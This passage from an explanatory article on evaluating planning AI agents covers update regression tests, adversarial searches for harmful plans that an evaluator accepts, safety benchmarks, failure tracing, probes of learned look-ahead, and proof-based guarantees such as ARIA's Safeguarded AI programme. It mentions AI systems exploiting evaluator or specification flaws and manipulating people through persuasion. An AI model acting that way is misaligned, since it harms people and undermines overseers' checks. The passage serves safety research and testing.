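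They recommend fixing that set and choosing the pass marks before anyone looks at the results. The builder then runs the old and new agents on the same cases, adding any hazards discovered since the last release. To detect decision-critical errors (DCE) after an update, Wang and colleagues compare the planner's safety judgements under the two world models. Let G(M, z, A) be the list of judgements that the planner makes with world model M in state z about a set of plans A. For an old model M and a new model M′:

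DCE(M, M′) = 1 if G(M, z, A) ≠ G(M′, z, A), and 0 otherwise

Suppose plans must keep the cart at least one metre from people. If the predicted distance falls from 1.30 to 1.10 metres, the plan is still allowed and the test result is 0. If it falls from 1.05 to 0.95 metres, the result is 1, although the prediction changed by only half as much. The test doesn't show which model is right, so someone has to measure the real distance to find out.

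The new agent can next run in *shadow mode*, where it plans but the old agent still controls the cart. This shows how the new agent handles real observations, but not the consequences of its own actions. A small release with limited authority can test those consequences, provided the builder can restore the old combination of parts. Wang and colleagues present these steps as recommendations, and they found little research that follows a system through repeated updates.

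### Searching for the worst plan the evaluator accepts

Closed-loop runs test the plans that the agent happens to choose. A builder can also look deliberately for harmful plans that it might choose later, by giving the planner's own search a different aim:

maximise H(plan) subject to U(plan) ≥ t

U is the evaluator's score, t is the lowest score that the agent would act on, and H is an independent measure of harm. In the kitchen example, with t set to 0.8, only the two plans that combine bleach and ammonia score high enough for the agent to act on. A chemist who reviewed them would immediately see the danger.

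*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by David Dalrymple (davidad), suggests something similar for written goals. Some of the proposed AI assistants would look for sequences of events that satisfy the current goals but that people would strongly disapprove of. These examples would help people notice what they had forgotten to specify.

It also helps to compare a fixed set of plans in the agent's world model and in an independent simulator, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Here are four invented routes for the cart.

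| Route | Score in the agent's model | Score in the simulator | Safe in the simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | No |
| B | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| C | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| D | Rejected as unsafe | 8 | Yes |

The agent chooses A, while the best safe route is D. The *selection regret*, which is the difference between their scores in the simulator, is only 1 point even though A is dangerous. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend also counting the dangerous plans that the agent accepts and the safe ones that it rejects. The builder should also check how often the proposer suggests a safe plan, because even a perfect ranking doesn't help if every candidate is dangerous.

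One harmful plan is enough to prove that the evaluator has a flaw. Finding none is much weaker evidence, because a longer search might succeed, so the test needs a much larger search budget than the agent will have. Correcting the evaluator on the harmful plans found doesn't prove that it has no other flaws. Tseng and colleagues kept finding new ways to beat Go programs that had learned to resist earlier attacks.

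### Why safe steps don't guarantee safe plans

Two 2026 studies suggest that judging single actions is a poor substitute for judging whole plans, though it takes less work. Both studies tested language models that write a complete plan in one go, without tree search, so the results apply only indirectly to planning agents.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on household hazards. In the first part, a model read a description of a room and judged whether one action, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot, was safe. Half of the 1,000 examples were dangerous. In the second part, the model planned a whole task, such as boiling a potato. These rooms had 96 objects and 12 potential hazards on average, and the tasks took about 22 steps. A text-based simulator checked for hazards before every action and again at the end, when the stove should be off. Each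 of the 243 tasks had at least one safe solution.

Four models recognised more than 91% of the dangerous actions.

| Model | Dangerous actions recognised | Plans without hazards, basic prompt | Plans without hazards, best prompt | Safe and successful plans, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 99.2% | 37.5% | 84.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 53.1% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 96.4% | 31.3% | 72.4% | 63.8% |
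| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 28.0% | 50.8% | 31.3% |

The better prompts added examples of safe plans, written safety advice or an instruction to review the plan for hazards. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate judge of single actions overall, counting safe and dangerous ones together, yet at best only about half of its plans were free of hazards. (Farag and colleagues give this figure as 51.65% in their text, but in their detailed results that number belongs to another model.)

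Some of the gap may come from having many hazards in one room. A model that recognises each hazard 91.8% of the time, independently of the others, will recognise all 12 only 36% of the time. If it recognises each one 99.2% of the time, that rises to 91%. This estimate is rough because a plan can avoid some hazards by using other objects. It also can't explain why Gemini-3-pro scored only 37.5% with the basic prompt. The prompt for single actions included a safety reminder, but the basic planning prompt omitted it to test whether models would apply their safety knowledge without guidance.

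The share of plans without hazards can also be misleading by itself, because a plan that fails early probably encounters fewer hazards. With the basic prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B had the same share as Gemini-3-pro but completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 93%.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the second study, was published in April and is larger, with 12,279 planning tasks for robots. In one, a robot has to put down a knife, and the description mentions that a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task but counts as dangerous, while shutting it in a drawer is safe. The model has to infer the danger. A program then checks the plan against fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on grading by another model.

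Zhang and colleagues ran 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The best planner, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of them, but it produced dangerous plans for about 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest, but nearly one in five of its working plans was dangerous. Among 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of plans that worked ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share that avoided danger, whether or not the plan worked, ranged only from 38% to 57%.

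They found that the share of tasks a model completes safely is close to F × I, where F is the share of plans that work and I is the share that avoid danger. If both are 50%, about 25% of plans work safely and another 25% work but do harm. If a better model raises F to 100% and leaves I unchanged, both shares double to 50%. A builder who counted only the safe successes would see an improvement and miss the increase in harm.

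A larger action set can make an agent's plans less safe. When Zhang and colleagues added up to 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini still produced working plans nearly every time, but its safety score fell by 22.9 percentage points. Builders should therefore test an agent with the full set of actions it will have in use.

Both studies used models available in 2025, and newer ones may do better. A tree search could also check every predicted step with a model that is good at judging single actions. Farag and colleagues found that reviewing a plan before running it usually made it safer, which suggests such checks would help. But a search that examines many plans would tend to find dangerous steps that the check misses.

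### Tracing a failure to its source

When a test fails, for example because the cart hits a worker, the builder has to find out which part to repair. Wang and colleagues divide an agent's work into six stages and assign the failure to the first stage where something relevant to safety went wrong.

| Stage | What the builder checks |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | Did the training data include people stepping out, and did the camera record the worker in time? |
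| State and memory | Did the latent state keep her position after she went behind the shelf? |
| Prediction | Did the world model predict a collision from that state? |
| Evaluation and planning | Did the evaluator penalise the collision, and did the search consider a safer plan? |
| Action and control | Did the brakes carry out the plan in time? |
| Feedback and update | Had an earlier update damaged the model or removed a safeguard? |

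If the data had no examples of a person stepping out from behind a shelf, that gap caused both the wrong prediction and the bad plan. Raising the penalty for collisions wouldn't help, because the model would still predict no collision.

The builder can test an explanation by replaying the accident in a simulator and correcting one stage at a time. If the cart stops once its state includes the worker's true position, the later stages work in this case. If it drives on, at least one later stage is also faulty. Wang and colleagues suggest further tests, such as changing how far ahead the model predicts and checking whether the search tends to choose plans the model is uncertain about.

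All this requires a record of what happened at each stage, including any rescue. If a backup controller stops the cart just in time but the log records only a successful delivery, the next round of training may treat the dangerous approach as normal driving. Even with good records, some failures have no single identifiable source. Wang and colleagues found no test that covers the whole chain from the internal state to physical harm, recovery and later updates.

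### Reading the search tree

A search tree makes the middle stages much easier to check, because it records the actions the agent considered, the states it predicted and the scores it gave them. If the branch the cart chose shows a clear aisle, the state estimate or the prediction was wrong. If the branch shows a collision with a high score, the evaluator scored it wrongly. If no branch has the cart waiting for the worker to pass, the proposer may never have proposed waiting.

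But the tree doesn't record why the proposer selected those actions or how the value function computed its estimates. Both are usually neural networks, which may themselves have learned to look ahead.

Erik Jenner and colleagues found such look-ahead in 2024 in the Leela Chess Zero network, run without its search. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. The researchers altered a position slightly so that its best move no longer worked, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered position into a run on the original. For most squares, this made little difference. But when they copied the numbers for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, the network often stopped favouring the correct first move. Its choice therefore depended on information about a later move. In positions with one clear best line,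 a simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues found more extensive planning in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent had learned by trial and error, with no explicit world model or search program. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would later step onto it and the direction in which it would push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a map of the agent's intended route, which grew and changed while the agent was still processing the puzzle. To check that the agent used this map, the researchers altered the agent's internal numbers to represent a different route, and the agent tended to follow the new one. The plans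 emerged during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

Both results mean that a limit on the explicit tree may not limit how far the agent looks ahead, though they come from games with simple rules and neither shows that a network has goals of its own. If the joining code searches two steps ahead and the proposer has learned to plan ten, the shortlist may contain the first step of a ten-step plan. A builder should run the proposer alone on tasks that require foresight, and use probes and changes like these to check how it chooses.

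### Proving that a limit holds

Tests cover only some of the situations that an agent may meet. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose to prove limits that hold for every situation in a mathematical model. Their scheme combines a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a *specification* that defines acceptable outcomes, and a *verifier* that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification. Ideally, people could inspect and understand this world model, unlike the networks that most planners use.

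The model will never be exact, so davidad suggests using a whole set of models that should include one close to reality. The proof then has to show that

P_M(harm | π) ≤ ε for every model M in the set

where π is the policy that the AI will follow and ε is the highest acceptable risk.

Suppose that, in every model in the set, a worker steps in front of the cart on at most 4 trips in 10,000, and the cart fails to stop in at most 1% of those cases. The risk of a collision is then at most 4 in a million per trip. The specification allows a 1% chance of a collision in 2,000 trips. A proof that the cart meets it can use a function B that equals 1 after a collision and otherwise equals the number of trips left multiplied by 4 in a million. Each safe trip lowers B by 4 in a million, which offsets the chance of at most 4 in a million that B jumps to 1, so B never rises on average. Since B starts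 at 0.8%, the chance of a collision is at most 0.8%, which is within the specification.

Finding such a function for a complicated agent is hard, but checking one can be much easier. The builder can therefore let a powerful AI search for the proof without trusting that AI, as long as the small program that checks the proof is correct. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Davidad argues that only a proof covering all cases can rule out failures in situations that nobody tested. He also expects a failed attempt to be harmless, because nobody would deploy an agent without a proof.

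The proof has an obvious weakness, which is that it applies to the models and not directly to the world. If workers actually step out on one trip in 100, the same calculation gives a limit of 20%. The proof of 0.8% is still correct for the models, but it doesn't describe the warehouse. Someone could also use a model that leaves out the air to prove that the mopping robot is safe.

A commenter on Davidad's list doubts that the method can work even in principle for a realistic world model, because there are too many states and actions to check. The verifier would have to group similar states, so the result would depend on how well it grouped them. Davidad replies that a proof can account for the grouping and still give a valid limit, though the limit may be too loose to justify using the agent. He doesn't expect existing methods to scale well, and he thinks the hard part is building a suitable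 framework for world models.

Other critics doubt that people can write the specification. One asks how it could rule out an AI that uses persuasion to make everyone "effectively insane", since telling manipulation from good argument seems to require a full account of human values. Davidad would have the AI propose a policy with a proof about its effects, rather than argue about what people should want. He would also penalise plans that move the world away from its ordinary course, and keep the model vague about how people behave. The critic answers that any useful plan changes the future in countless ways, and it is unclear how the penalty would allow those changes but forbid propaganda.

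A commenter on davidad's earlier proposal warned that an AI able to find a suitable policy will also tend to exploit any flaw in the theorem, a problem familiar from planners. Proof removes errors in checking plans against the specification, but a search can still find harmful plans that the specification permits. The commenter suggested starting with a toy example in which everyone can see whether the method works.

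### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to develop this approach through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme aimed at quantitative safety guarantees for AI. The programme's Technical Area 1 was to build a language and tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Technical Area 2 was to fund a dedicated team to develop the AI abilities that the method needs.

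In November 2025, ARIA stopped choosing a team for the main phase of Technical Area 2. The programme's leadership explained in an interview (ARIA, 2025) that the last four or five frontier models had improved so quickly that many of these abilities would probably arrive without special funding. The programme put more effort into the tools instead. In 2026, Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director, and ARIA announced a shift towards practical applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

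ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in real use are correct. These are easier to verify than a planner in the open world, because a program's code defines most of what it can do, whereas nobody has a complete description of a warehouse. Dalrymple has become more cautious about timing. According to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), he told The Guardian that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, and that the most realistic course is technical work to control and limit the harm.

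The joining code is probably the best place for a planner's builder to start with proof, because it is short and its rules are exact. The builder could try to prove that it never sends an action outside the permitted list, or that it always stops when an operator tells it to. For the mopping robot, a proof could cover the rule about rinsing the floor before changing tanks.
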